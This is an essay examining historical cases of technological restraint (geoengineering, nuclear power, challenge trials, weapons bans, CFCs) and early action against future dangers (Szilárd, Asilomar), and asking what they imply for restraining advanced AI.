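Technological restraint means delaying, limiting or giving up a technology that someone had reason to want. Determinists expect restraint to fail whenever a technology offers a large, quick advantage that nothing else provides. They think it worked with nuclear power and human cloning because each lacked one of these features. Testing that view requires cases in which people held back from a technology that they could have had and that would have been very valuable to them.

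### Three resisted temptations

The *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, run by AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI is likely to develop, collects cases in which somebody might have expected to gain substantially from a technology but did not pursue it, because of harms that would fall mainly on others. The researchers find candidates by brainstorming, asking around and reading, then pick a promising one and work through a set of questions about it. This is a reasonable way to learn how restraint happens, but it can't show how often it happens, because nobody was collecting the cases in which people pursued the technology despite such harms.

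*Resisted Technological Temptation* (AI Impacts, 2023) contains the three finished studies, all by Jeffrey Heninger. The largest estimated benefit is from geoengineering, or deliberate large-scale intervention in the climate. Aircraft would release particles into the stratosphere to reflect a little sunlight back into space. No country has tried this, although Heninger estimates that it would cost $1–10 billion a year directly and bring global benefits of roughly $1–10 trillion a year by the middle of the century.

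Opponents of solar geoengineering first held it back through a taboo on writing about it. Until 2006, climate scientists published only one or two papers on the subject each year. Then the atmospheric chemist Paul Crutzen, a Nobel laureate, broke the taboo, and by 2009 researchers were publishing more than 50 a year. But most climate scientists remained opposed, and government funders, who follow their lead, rarely paid for research. When someone proposed an outdoor experiment, a few environmental groups, working with indigenous groups where they could, persuaded committees and governments to refuse it. Governments were then unwilling to deploy the technology because nobody had measured its risks outdoors.

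The trillions of dollars in benefits from solar geoengineering would be spread across the whole world, so no single government could collect them. Heninger estimates that a large country acting alone would gain about $10 billion a year, between 0.1% and 1% of the global figure. A coastal city could build flood defences for the same cost as geoengineering or less, and an oil company might barely break even. The global figure is also open to dispute. Gruener (2026), in *A Plan to Answer the Sunlight Reflection Question*, writes that after six decades nobody can say whether the world could ever use the technique responsibly. Breakthrough Journal's *Why I Oppose Solar Geoengineering* questions even the research, partly because its author thinks climate change has so far had only marginal effects on human societies.

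The restraint on solar geoengineering may not last much longer. Harvard University announced in 2024 that it would not go ahead with SCoPEx, its proposed stratospheric experiment. But by September 2026 the start-up Stardust had raised $75 million to develop reflective particles and wanted governments as customers, according to Young's *Stardust has raised $75m to develop sunlight-reflecting particles* (2026). A British government agency was spending £56.8 million on a programme that included small outdoor experiments. In October more than 250 people attended a summit on the subject in Reykjavik, only a few years after hundreds of researchers had called for an end to public funding of such work. Heatmap News' *Geoengineering’s Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026) links the change to the growing belief that the world will miss its climate targets. If that is right, the taboo weakened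 when people began to think they might need the technology.

Nuclear power is a better test, because one country can build reactors and use the electricity itself. Countries made very different choices. France gets about 70 per cent of its electricity from reactors. Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987, after the Chernobyl disaster, and Italy shut its four plants by 1990. When a later government planned new ones, 94 per cent of voters rejected them. Germany decided to close its plants after the Fukushima accident in 2011. AI Impacts cites a study by the economists Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, who estimated that shutting half the plants added $1.6 billion a year to operating costs and caused about 1,100 extra deaths a year from air pollution. They put the benefit of avoiding nuclear waste and accidents at about $0.2 billion a year.

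The United States never banned nuclear power, but local protests grew into national organisations and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission kept tightening its safety rules, sometimes while plants were half built. According to AI Impacts, reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build and cost nine times as much as those begun in the 1960s. Since 1978 American companies have started and finished only two reactors, Vogtle 3 and 4 in Georgia. These cost about $35 billion, or roughly $15,700 per kilowatt of capacity, according to *Can America Build Nuclear Again?*. Not all of this expense came from changing rules, because designers also made newer reactors larger and more complex so that they could survive a core meltdown or the impact of an aircraft (Cato Institute, 2025).

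To estimate what Americans gave up, Heninger supposes that cheaper reactors replaced coal for a fifth of the country's electricity, or 800 million megawatt-hours a year. Each year, this would save $16 billion, at $20 per megawatt-hour, and prevent about 20,000 deaths through cleaner air. If the reactors replaced natural gas instead, they would save almost no money and prevent about 2,000 deaths a year. In either case, much of the benefit would go to people who breathe the air, and power companies can't charge them for it.

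This restraint is weakening too. In May 2025 the White House ordered a reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. AI Now Institute's *Fission for Algorithms* (2025) argues that governments are undermining nuclear safety rules to power AI.

In a human challenge trial, researchers give volunteers a vaccine and then deliberately expose them to the disease. This can produce a result in two months, while an ordinary trial takes longer because researchers have to wait for volunteers to catch the disease by chance. During the Covid-19 pandemic, 38,000 people offered to take part in challenge trials, but researchers did not run one until regulators had approved several vaccines. AI Impacts attributes the delay to regulators and to institutional review boards, the ethics committees that approve medical research in the United States. Congress created the boards in 1974 after a series of scandals.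 The public will blame a board for approving a fatal trial but rarely for the deaths of patients while it deliberates.

Heninger calculates that challenge trials could have brought vaccines forward by two months. The pandemic cost the United States an estimated $10–22 trillion over 25 months, so two months fewer would have saved $0.8–1.8 trillion. The Prindle Institute's *Medical Challenge Trials* reports another estimate, that the trials would have saved one to eight months and at least 720,000 years of life.

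The two-month figure looks optimistic on Heninger's own evidence. Before a challenge trial, researchers have to grow the virus to medical standards and find a safe dose, which takes at least eight months. Had they begun in January 2020, when scientists published the virus's genome, they could have started the trial in September and finished in November. Pfizer published the results of its ordinary trial that November. To finish much sooner, researchers would have had to prepare much faster or skip the preparation. Heninger considers exposing volunteers directly to infected people, which might have saved six months, but he calls that estimate very speculative, partly because factories might not have been able to produce the vaccine any sooner.

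It is also unclear whether anyone could have profited. Heninger thinks Pfizer or Moderna would probably have made billions of dollars more by selling its vaccine two months earlier. In AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, a summary of the three studies, a colleague doubts this, because demand was not changing quickly and the companies would have sold their doses anyway. The summary gives uncertainty about who could capture the value as the biggest reason to doubt that these cases show strong resistance to temptation. It leaves open whether the real temptation was closer to $10 billion or $1 trillion.

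That doubt matters a great deal for AI. People have given up enormous benefits that would have been spread thinly over the whole world, which is much easier than giving up a fortune of their own. Germany's closure of its nuclear reactors is the best counterexample, since the government accepted a clear national loss. But Germany could buy coal and gas instead, and it had no rival that could use reactors to defeat it.

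### Technologies that people forget

*Paths Untaken* (2022), an essay by Matthijs Maas published by Verfassungsblog, covers a much wider range of cases. The American government gave up plans for nuclear-powered cruise missiles and several space-based missile defences because of concerns about their risks and treaty commitments. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all abandoned "death dust", a weapon that would have spread radioactive material. The physicist Edward Teller planned a bomb with a yield of ten gigatons, about 670,000 times that of the Hiroshima bomb, but nobody built it. Maas also reports that states abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they began or considered.

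Many of Maas's other examples aren't cases of people resisting anything. Weavers went about five thousand years without the flying shuttle, introduced in 1733, apparently because nobody had thought of it. Maas attributes the early decline of electric cars to a belief that petrol cars were more masculine and to a taste for touring, but the batteries of the time stored so little energy that these can hardly be the main reasons. Nuclear-powered aircraft were costly as well as dangerous, so their abandonment is weak evidence that people will turn down something useful.

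His argument about memory is more important than any single example. People remember the weapons that states built, but the ones they didn't build are barely recorded, if at all. When historians do find one, they may assume it would never have worked. Suppose governments held back 20 of 100 tempting technologies, and historians know about all 80 that were built but only 5 of the 20 that were not. The record would then show restraint in 5 of 85 cases, or about 6 per cent, when the true share was 20 per cent.

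Other errors inflate the record of restraint. Lists of abandoned projects include many that engineers dropped because they were useless. A government that secretly breaks a ban appears to be keeping it until somebody finds out. Unfinished cases, such as geoengineering, count as successes for now. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists more than a dozen further candidates, from airships to nuclear explosions in construction, but AI Impacts has not investigated them. I don't think anyone can say on this evidence what share of tempting technologies people have resisted. The cases are more useful for comparing the conditions in which restraint held with those in which it failed.

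### Weapons, codes, clones and refrigerators

Nuclear weapons are the best-known failure of restraint, though only a partial one. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy, but the Soviet Union rejected it. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) concludes from the literature that rivals won't consider a proposal fair if it locks in one country's lead. By the mid-1980s the world had about 70,000 warheads.

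Only nine countries have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than could build them. If ten of the programmes that Maas counts produced a bomb, including that of South Africa, which later dismantled its weapons, then between 68 and 74 per cent did not. Several of the states that gave up, such as South Korea and Taiwan, did so under American pressure and could rely on American protection instead. The superpowers had no such protector and never stopped their programmes. In AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, Heninger notes that the most powerful nuclear explosion took place in 1961, and he thinks test bans probably helped stop bombs from getting more powerful. More accurate missiles also helped by making very large bombs less useful.

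Reactors and enrichment plants are hard to hide, which helped inspectors in nuclear arms control. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) counts more than a dozen nuclear agreements with verification requirements since the Second World War, and only two major ones in other fields. One of those, on conventional forces in Europe, has since collapsed.

Biological weapons show what can happen when a ban has no inspections. The United States ended its offensive programme in 1969 without waiting for other countries, and three years later it signed the Biological Weapons Convention along with the Soviet Union. The Soviet government then secretly expanded its own programme. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, whose deaths officials blamed on contaminated meat. Western governments learned how large the programme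 was only after a senior scientist defected in 1989.

Diplomats have never managed to add a verification system to the convention. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) gives three reasons: private firms are involved as well as governments, capable researchers work all over the world, and most of the research has peaceful uses. All three also apply to AI. The United States still held back despite Soviet cheating, most likely because it had nuclear weapons and little need for germs that are hard to control. A state that had given up superintelligence would find it much harder to ignore a rival's cheating.

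The American government delayed the spread of strong encryption but could do little more once the software existed and had paying customers. It classed encryption software as a munition and controlled its export. These rules held back private use until 1996, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty that treats them as a precedent for restricting AI research. But in 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann had released PGP, a free encryption program, and people soon copied it around the world. The restrictions failed within a few years of the internet becoming popular. Companies needed encryption to take payments online, and American firms complained that foreign competitors could sell products they could not.

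The norm against human cloning has held so far. Nobody has credibly reported the birth of a cloned person in the three decades since Scottish scientists cloned Dolly the sheep. However, Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 attempts, and few parents would accept such odds when they could use ordinary fertility treatment. Gene editing is a little harder to restrain. In 2018 the Chinese researcher He Jiankui broke the norm against it when he announced that he had edited the genes of twin girls. A court later sent him to prison, and no industry followed him.

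The most complete success was with chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators and spray cans until scientists found that they destroy the ozone layer. In 1987 governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol, which first limited CFC production and later phased it out. Every country eventually joined. CFCs were already profitable and widely used, and restraint that late in a technology's development is rare.

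Substitutes for CFCs made the Montreal Protocol much easier to put in place. Chemical companies expected to sell the replacements, and their customers still got refrigerators. A determinist could say, mostly correctly, that the protocol only redirected an industry and never required anyone to do without. But governments had helped to bring about the substitutes that made their treaty workable, through the prospect of regulation. DuPont, the largest manufacturer, shelved its research on substitutes around 1980, when regulation looked unlikely, and resumed it in 1986, when regulation looked likely.

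Violations were also easy to detect without inspecting factories, because the banned gases ended up in the air. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years. Researchers used data from monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan to trace much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions soon fell again.

### Which conditions favour restraint, and how AI compares

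Scharre and Lamberth (2022) argue that the success of arms control depends on whether states want a ban, given how useful and how horrible the weapon seems, and on whether a ban is feasible. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) gives four conditions for success: a clear line between what is allowed and what is not, a weapon whose perceived horribleness outweighs its military value, a way to check compliance, and a small number of necessary parties. Horribleness alone does not reliably predict success. European governments agreed in 1899 not to use shells filled with poison gas, but their armies were using gas on a large scale by 1915.

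The civilian cases also suggest that a technology is easier to hold back before it makes money. Governments could wait for geoengineering because nobody was earning money from it, whereas encryption had customers almost at once. Early intervention seems to work better than late. Scientists kept geoengineering in the laboratory for decades simply by not running experiments. When American and German companies stopped developing new reactors, the rest of the world did not develop them instead. Heninger notes that a recent experimental reactor in China uses a design that Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee was running in the 1960s. He concludes that preventing an innovation is much easier than preventing its spread.

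AI is harder to hold back than the technologies that were restrained because it offers a larger advantage. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, argue that AI could greatly amplify a state's power, and that this is why the United States and China are investing so much in it. In *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), Ali Dasdan compares AI with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons on eight dimensions and finds it harder to restrain on most of them. He thinks that AI has no substitute and that it brings prestige rather than the disgrace attached to poison gas. These are one author's qualitative judgements, but the main ones are hard to dispute. A company that gave up superintelligence could still serve many of its customers with narrower systems, but those would do little to reassure a government that expected its rival to go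 further.

The main reason to think AI could be restrained is that few companies make advanced chips or train leading models. In *The Closing Window* (2026), MIRI researcher Peter Barnett (not the Barnett of Mechanize) examines how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. He notes that the United States and China dominate both the technology and world politics, so a treaty could plausibly start with those two.

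Violations are easy to see while a model is being trained and nearly invisible once it is finished. Training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, which need a large building and a lot of electricity. Running the finished model takes only a few chips, and a thief could carry a copy on a single disk. Nobody knows how to prove to another government that every copy has been deleted. Barnett therefore thinks preventing the training of a dangerous model is far easier than containing one afterwards.

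Even the stage that is visible now may become harder to detect, because better methods cut the computing power needed for a given ability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year, depending on the estimate. A model that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take 100 of the same chips after a little over six years at the slow rate, or after about 20 months at the fast one. A ban would also have to slow research into these methods, and inspectors would find that research harder to monitor than buildings.

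| Condition | Where it mattered | AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Substitutes | CFCs had them | Against restraint: narrower AI replaces only part of the value |
| Size and speed of the advantage | Cloning offers little, and slowly | Against: large and possibly sudden |
| Visibility of violations | CFCs show up in the air; germ weapons stayed hidden | Mixed: large training runs are visible, copies and research are not |
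| Number of actors | Few states could make a bomb | For, while chips and leading developers remain few |
| Intermediate profits | Encryption sold at once; geoengineering earned nothing | Against: each better model already makes money |
| Stage of development | Scientists stopped geoengineering before field tests | Against for AI in general; less so for superintelligence, which nobody has yet built |

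A dozen cases are too few to show how much each condition in the table matters. CFCs were already in millions of homes, but governments still phased them out because there were substitutes and violations were visible. The conditions can also change. DuPont's laboratories changed one by developing substitutes for CFCs, and Barnett recommends that governments preserve another by keeping chip-making concentrated. Maas thinks that the features that helped past restraint are weaker or missing for AI, but that the record should still make people less pessimistic than they would be if they thought only about rivalry between states.

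Restraint would also have to be more complete for AI than for nuclear power. Two nuclear power stations are about twice as risky as one, so a country that builds half as many removes about half the danger. If a single superintelligent system could endanger everyone, restraint in thirty countries would achieve little, except perhaps a delay, if a thirty-first went ahead. But the restraint might not have to last very long. Most of Heninger's precedents are pauses of about fifty years, which is far short of a permanent ban but would give researchers a very long time to try to make AI safe. According to Heninger, even Matthew Barnett, later a co-founder of Mechanize, has argued that ordinary regulation might hold AI research back for fifty years.

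### Accident, design and the price of holding back

Maas writes that English investors avoided mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed Parliament had outlawed them. The case counts against technological determinism, since a misunderstanding delayed a useful technology. But nobody intended the delay, so the case does not show that people can stop a technology on purpose.

The German phase-out, the Montreal Protocol and the campaigns against geoengineering experiments were all deliberate. American nuclear power is harder to classify. Heninger isn't sure whether activists deliberately used regulation to halt construction or whether regulators had no reason to care if anyone built a plant. The review boards protect the subjects of experiments, as Congress intended, but they also have the unintended effect of slowing down vaccines in a pandemic.

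Deliberate restraint can also be a mistake. If Heninger's figures are roughly right, the campaign against nuclear power killed far more people through air pollution than it saved from radiation. The substitutes for CFCs spared the ozone layer, but many were powerful greenhouse gases, and governments agreed in 2016 to cut those as well. Many websites still supported the weak encryption that American rules had once required for exports, and in 2015 researchers showed that attackers could force connections to use it.

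Restraint can prolong the ignorance used to justify it. Opponents of geoengineering experiments say that nobody has shown the technique to be safe, which is partly because nobody has been allowed to run the experiments. If a ban on advanced AI also stopped researchers from studying how such systems fail, they could know little more when it ended than when it began.

People also disagree about how much would be lost in a long pause. The writer Scott Alexander, whom Heninger quotes, puts the chance that AI destroys the world at about 20 per cent. But he thinks that without AI there is a better than even chance that within a century people will be dead or in steep decline. Heninger finds this forecast for a world without AI far too gloomy. He says that someone told in 1978 that American companies would build almost no new reactors for 45 years might have predicted a war or an economic collapse,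 but other industries kept growing. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because Americans had coal, gas and eventually cheap solar panels to use instead, whereas a society that gave up superintelligence might be giving up faster progress in nearly every field.

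## Attempts to prepare for a danger years ahead

Most of the technologies that people held back already existed, or engineers had a good idea of how to make them. When MIRI asked in 2013 what anyone could usefully do about superintelligence, nobody knew how to build it. AI Impacts' *Examples of early action on risks* (2016) lists six features that might make such early work unlikely to succeed. The danger is unlike earlier ones, few leading scientists are worried about it, and predicting it takes a complicated argument. The remedy has little other use, people get hardly any feedback on whether it will work, and they start work at least fifteen years before the danger is expected.

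If history contains few successes at preparing for a danger years ahead, the reason may be that attempts failed or that hardly anyone tried. Only a record of failed attempts would be a good reason for pessimism. Katja Grace, then a researcher at MIRI, examined two cases that people often cite as successes: the physicist Leó Szilárd's efforts to keep nuclear weapons from Nazi Germany, and the 1975 Asilomar conference on genetic engineering. She aimed to check whether the basic story of each is true, according to MIRI's *New report* (2015) and its companion on Szilárd.

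### A patent on a reaction that nobody had found

In 1933 Szilárd, a Hungarian who had fled Berlin for London, thought of the nuclear chain reaction. If a neutron hits an atomic nucleus and the nucleus releases two neutrons, those can hit two more nuclei, and so on. After 80 doublings there would be about 10²⁴ neutrons, roughly one for each atom in half a kilogram of uranium. He applied for a patent in 1934, eleven years before the first atomic bomb. The British War Office turned down his request to keep the patent secret, but the Admiralty agreed in 1936, after he warned of bombs "very many thousand times more powerful than ordinary bombs".

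Szilárd was right that a chain reaction was possible, that it could produce such a bomb and, later, that the bomb might matter in a war with Germany. But his patent achieved very little. MIRI's *New report* on the Szilárd case, which summarises Grace's findings, leaves open whether he meant the patent to keep the idea secret or to bring it to the military's attention, and concludes that it did neither. In *Interview with Alex Wellerstein* (2014), Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, told Grace he thought Szilárd wanted to interest the military, because officials with technical training would have to examine a secret weapons patent. Szilárd hoped they would then pay for research, but they didn't.

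They had good reason to refuse. The patent described uses for a reaction that is triggered by one neutron and releases more than one, but nobody knew of any such reaction. Szilárd planned to bombard one element after another until he found it, starting with iridium, 15 places from uranium in the periodic table. Some of his proposed mechanisms relied on particles that nobody had shown to exist. Wellerstein calls him "half-crank and half-visionary" and sees no good reason for anyone in 1934 to have thought the idea would work. A government that funded every proposal with so little evidence behind it would have wasted nearly all its money.

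Szilárd's years of thought became useful only after December 1938, when chemists in Berlin split the uranium nucleus. He saw at once that this process, fission, might be the reaction he had been looking for. His lead in physics was small. According to Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, Enrico Fermi, Frédéric Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer all had the idea of a fission chain reaction within about a week of one another, but Szilárd was years ahead of them in thinking about what to do next.

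### The campaign for secrecy

In 1935 Szilárd suggested that physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries should share dangerous results only among themselves. He predicted that many people would find it "premature to take some action until it will be too late". *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) uses letters and interviews to reconstruct what happened when he tried to carry out the plan.

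Fermi's first response was "Nuts!" Szilárd recalled that he and Fermi both wanted to be cautious but disagreed about what caution required. Fermi thought it meant playing down something that would probably never happen, while Szilárd thought it meant assuming the worst and preparing for it. More physics would not have settled their disagreement, which can arise over any danger that is serious but uncertain.

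On 2 February 1939 Szilárd wrote to Joliot-Curie in Paris that he might soon send a cable proposing secrecy. Weeks passed without a cable, and Fermi wrote to Paris without mentioning secrecy, so the French team assumed that the Americans had dropped the idea. In March the team published its discovery that fission releases neutrons. On 31 March a cable finally went out, proposing that journals accept papers on fission, to record who had been first, but delay printing them, while laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark exchanged manuscripts. Leading British physicists supported the plan, and a rival group in Washington promised to cooperate. Niels Bohr doubted that it would work but went along with it.

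The French refused on 7 April. They thought the secret was already out because an American news service had reported on neutrons from uranium, though that report concerned a different, harmless effect. They were also reluctant to lose credit and funding to competitors, and they doubted that everyone would keep an unprecedented pact promoted by two refugees. On 22 April they published an estimate of between three and four neutrons per fission. The true figure is about 2.5, but either is enough for a chain reaction. The article prompted scientists in Britain and Germany to alert their governments, and both countries soon had official research programmes.

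Weart thinks the plan came "within an inch of success" and that the French would have found it more plausible if Fermi or Bohr had written to them. But even a pact that included the French would probably have delayed the news by months rather than years, because several physicists had thought of the chain reaction within days of one another and German laboratories could have measured the neutrons themselves.

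A second attempt at secrecy went better. In 1940 Szilárd withheld his own paper on how to build a reactor and pressed Fermi to withhold a measurement of how carbon absorbs neutrons. The measurement showed that carbon absorbs very few, which makes it suitable for slowing neutrons down in a reactor. Fermi was furious, but the head of his group eventually asked him to keep quiet. German scientists later made the same measurement badly, wrongly rejected carbon and relied on heavy water, which they never had enough of. Szilárd also persuaded a physicist at Princeton to hold back a paper that pointed to plutonium, the easiest route to a bomb. After another laboratory published part of that route in June, the physicist Gregory Breit set up a committee to screen papers, and within weeks it controlled what American journals printed about fission.

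This is the best evidence that Szilárd changed anything. But as MIRI notes in its summary, the German project fell far behind for several unrelated reasons, so slowing it further may not have mattered. Secrecy also had a drawback. Ord writes that Soviet scientists noticed in 1940 that prominent physicists' names were disappearing from American journals, and inferred that the United States was working on a bomb.

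### The letter to Roosevelt and the people who decided

In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, drafted with Szilárd, that warned President Roosevelt about the possibility of a German bomb. Roosevelt set up an Advisory Committee on Uranium, which approved $6,000 for research and took months to hand it over. Wellerstein doubts that the letter affected when the bomb was built, although popular histories treat it as the beginning of the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the bomb. The turning point came in 1941, when a British committee reported that a bomb was feasible and its findings reached Vannevar Bush, the head of American wartime research. According to Ord, the United States spent about $15 million on nuclear work in the three years before it fully committed and $1.8 billion in the three years after.

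The essay *Are you really in a race?* argues that Germany decided against a full bomb programme in 1942, so the Americans were racing against nobody, and that their project mainly hastened a dangerous technology. If that is right, Szilárd's letter might have backfired had it been as influential as people think, and its limited influence may have been fortunate. His fear of a German bomb was reasonable in 1939, since nobody outside Germany could know what its government would decide three years later.

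In 1945 Szilárd visited James Byrnes, who was about to become Secretary of State, to argue against dropping the bomb on Japan and to propose that scientists advise the Cabinet. Byrnes recalled that Szilárd's manner and wish to take part in policymaking "made an unfavorable impression on me". Bohr had already spoken to Roosevelt and Winston Churchill about sharing control of the bomb with the Soviet Union, and they responded by agreeing to put him under surveillance. Samo Burja and Zachary Lerangis, who studied these attempts, concluded that prestige, expertise, good arguments and access to the powerful are not enough, and that only decision-makers can reliably affect decisions.

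Palladium's *Leo Szilard’s Failed Quest to Build a Ruling Class* (2021) compares Szilárd with Vannevar Bush, who got what he wanted. In 1940 Bush lined up support in the army, Congress and the White House for a new research agency, then got Roosevelt to approve it in less than ten minutes. His colleagues were used to working in a hierarchy, and he made deals and left policy to politicians. Szilárd had spent years planning a secret order of brilliant people who would guide society, but he could get his fellow scientists to do little more than sign petitions.

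This explains why Bush got his research programme, but it is less convincing about the arms race. Bush also wanted international control of atomic weapons. He lobbied the Secretary of War for it and wrote to President Truman in September 1945 to warn that a secret race could lead to "a very unhappy world". He had all the access and political skill that Szilárd lacked, and he failed too. The request seems to have mattered at least as much as the person making it, since Bush succeeded when he offered the government a weapon in wartime but failed when he asked it to give up an advantage over a rival.

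Szilárd did better after the war, when he began to build organisations and lobby Congress. He campaigned for civilian rather than military control of American atomic energy, and Congress chose civilian control in 1946. By then the bombing of Hiroshima had shown the public that the danger was real.

### What the Asilomar conference did

In 1972 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg at Stanford University joined DNA from *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut, to DNA from a virus that can cause cancer. The group planned to put the combined molecule into living bacteria, but Berg stopped after a colleague, Robert Pollack, objected. A year later Herbert Boyer described a technique that made it much easier to join the DNA of any two organisms. In July 1974 Berg and other leading scientists called for a voluntary moratorium on several kinds of experiment. Some biologists disagreed,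 but all complied.

*Money and murder* (Cobb, 2025) describes how about 150 people, 16 of them journalists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 to decide what should happen next. They feared that experiments might create gut bacteria that caused cancer or digested plant fibre, or microbes that resisted drugs. They ended the moratorium, matched safety precautions to the estimated danger of each experiment and put off the most dangerous ones. They also asked for weakened bacteria that could not survive outside a laboratory. The National Institutes of Health, which paid for most of the research, made the guidelines a condition of funding. Companies followed them too, although nobody could force them to.

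The NIH relaxed the guidelines as evidence of safety accumulated, and by 2015 they placed few limits on research. *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace 2015) concludes that the organisers achieved nearly all their immediate aims, but that the accidental hazards they feared turned out to be almost non-existent. Asilomar therefore cannot show that such precautions prevent a catastrophe.

Grace considers how much the precautions would have helped if the danger had been real. Suppose that a new organism escapes about once a month and better precautions halve the rate. If each escape causes a stomach ache, the precautions prevent half the harm. If the first escape would destroy civilisation, they delay the end by about a month. A moderate improvement in safety therefore helps a great deal with repeated small accidents but very little with a single irreversible one, unless people use the extra month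 to find something better.

She also found reasons to doubt the participants' judgement. Several noticed that scientists thought their own experiments safe and other people's risky, and Pollack said he would probably have explained away his own concerns if they had threatened his work. Many wanted above all to avoid outside regulation. A lawyer's talk on the last evening about liability for accidents apparently frightened them into agreeing on rules the next day. The weakened bacteria also turned out to be tougher than their makers had believed.

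The organisers deliberately left biological weapons off the agenda, although the Soviet Union was secretly expanding its programme at the time. They thought scientists could settle laboratory safety questions among themselves, but not political ones. Hurlbut (2025), in *Taking responsibility*, sees the conference's legacy in this model of scientific self-regulation rather than in any particular rule. The model suited a small field with one main funder. The astronomer Martin Rees suspects that voluntary agreement would be harder today, partly because competition and commercial pressure are stronger. Berg advises scientists who receive public money to act before commercial interests become involved, which is no longer possible with AI.

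Asilomar is also a poor example of early action. David Baltimore, one of the organisers, recalled that participants spent little time on dangers more than five years away, because experiments already possible kept them busy. Grace found no sign that anyone had predicted the new technique or prepared for it. The scientists took about three years to get from the first objection to a set of rules, starting from almost nothing.

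### A survey of twenty other cases

Two cases are very few, so AI Impacts looked for others. For its *Preliminary survey of prescient actions* (2020), Rick Korzekwa spent about half an hour on each of 20 leads, scored them from 0 to 10 on seven criteria, and took a weighted average.

| Criterion | Weight | What earns a high score |
|---|---|---|
| Years in advance | 20 | People acted long before the danger was due |
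| Feedback | 10 | They had little chance to learn from mistakes |
| Complex prediction | 5 | The solution depended on a complicated forecast |
| Novelty | 3 | Solutions to older problems would not do |
| Severity | 2 | The threat was of global importance |
| Scientific concern | 2 | Most scientists did not support the effort |
| Specificity | 2 | The solution was useful only against this threat |

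The score measures how closely a case resembles early work on AI, not whether anyone succeeded, so a failed effort could score 10. The average was 5.6. Szilárd, whom Korzekwa included for comparison, scored 7.24, and none of the new cases scored higher. The closest, at 7.11, was Alexander Fleming's 1945 warning that careless use of penicillin would produce resistant bacteria. Efforts to fix the year 2000 computer problem scored 5.76 and Asilomar 5.70. Korzekwa found no clear example of people acting decades ahead on a severe and complex problem without help from other scientists, similar past problems or feedback.

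These numbers are highly subjective. One person chose all the scores, and the first two criteria carry more than two-thirds of the total weight. On average, Korzekwa's high estimate for a case was 80 per cent above his low one, and for more than half the cases the high estimate was above Szilárd's 7.24. The gap of 0.13 between Szilárd and Fleming is therefore not meaningful. Half an hour also leaves room for mistakes. The survey puts Fleming's warning more than 20 years before the first documented cases of resistance, but researchers had described resistant bacteria in the early 1940s. Fleming was extrapolating from something already observed, which makes his case much less like a prediction of superintelligence.

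The cases differed most from work on AI on the feedback criterion. Their average score was 3.8 and none scored above 7, which means that people nearly always had some way to learn as they went, even where Korzekwa had expected otherwise. Officials who prepared for Hurricane Katrina could learn from earlier hurricanes, and Swiss generals who fortified the Alps could watch which weapons worked in other countries' wars.

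Korzekwa offers two explanations. Feedback may be common in nearly every field, in which case people working on AI should expect to find some too. Or AI may be a rare exception, because people might have only one chance to keep control of a system more capable than they are. A selection effect could also produce this result. People may seldom start projects that give no sign of progress, or abandon them before anybody else hears of them, so a search for known cases would find mostly projects with feedback.

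Work on codes that resist quantum computers, another of the survey's cases, supports the first explanation. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large enough quantum computer could break the codes that protect most internet traffic. Nobody had such a computer, but cryptographers could attack proposed replacements with ordinary ones. In 2022 two cryptographers broke SIKE, a promising replacement, in about an hour on a single processor core, and American officials approved the first standards for other replacements two years later. The cryptographers had useful feedback long before the danger arrived. But they could state exactly what it meant to break a code, and nobody can yet define a safe superintelligence that precisely.

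### How well people forecast

Preparing for a specific danger requires at least a rough forecast. Muehlhauser and Sinick listed people who had tried to act on forecasts of ten years or more. Three of their cases show different ways a forecast can fail to help.

In 1896 the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius calculated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the Earth by five or six degrees Celsius, somewhat more than most scientists expect today. He thought the change would take many centuries, and he later welcomed the prospect of a warmer climate. His physics was good, but nobody had reason to act on it because he misjudged how fast people would burn fuel and whether the result would be harmful.

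*The Limits to Growth* (1972) used a computer model of population, industry, food, pollution and resources. In its best-known scenario, growth ended within a hundred years and a steep decline followed. Economists objected that the model took too little account of how prices and inventions respond to scarcity. Half a century later, people still argue about whether the world is following that scenario, partly because the decline is not due yet. Someone who acted on the forecast in 1972 would have had to wait most of a lifetime to learn whether it was correct.

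WASH-1400, the American reactor safety study of 1975, tried to estimate the chance of accidents that had never happened. Its engineers worked out which combinations of failures could melt a reactor's core and multiplied the chances of each failure. They arrived at about one meltdown per 20,000 years of reactor operation. In 1978 reviewers praised the method but found that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty. By 2011 the world's power reactors had accumulated about 14,500 years of operation, and at least five had melted down at least partly, or roughly one per 2,900 years. The comparison is a little unfair, because the study covered only two American designs and one of the five meltdowns was at Chernobyl. The study was more useful for identifying what might go wrong than for estimating how often. It identified small leaks and operator errors as serious dangers, and these caused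 the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979.

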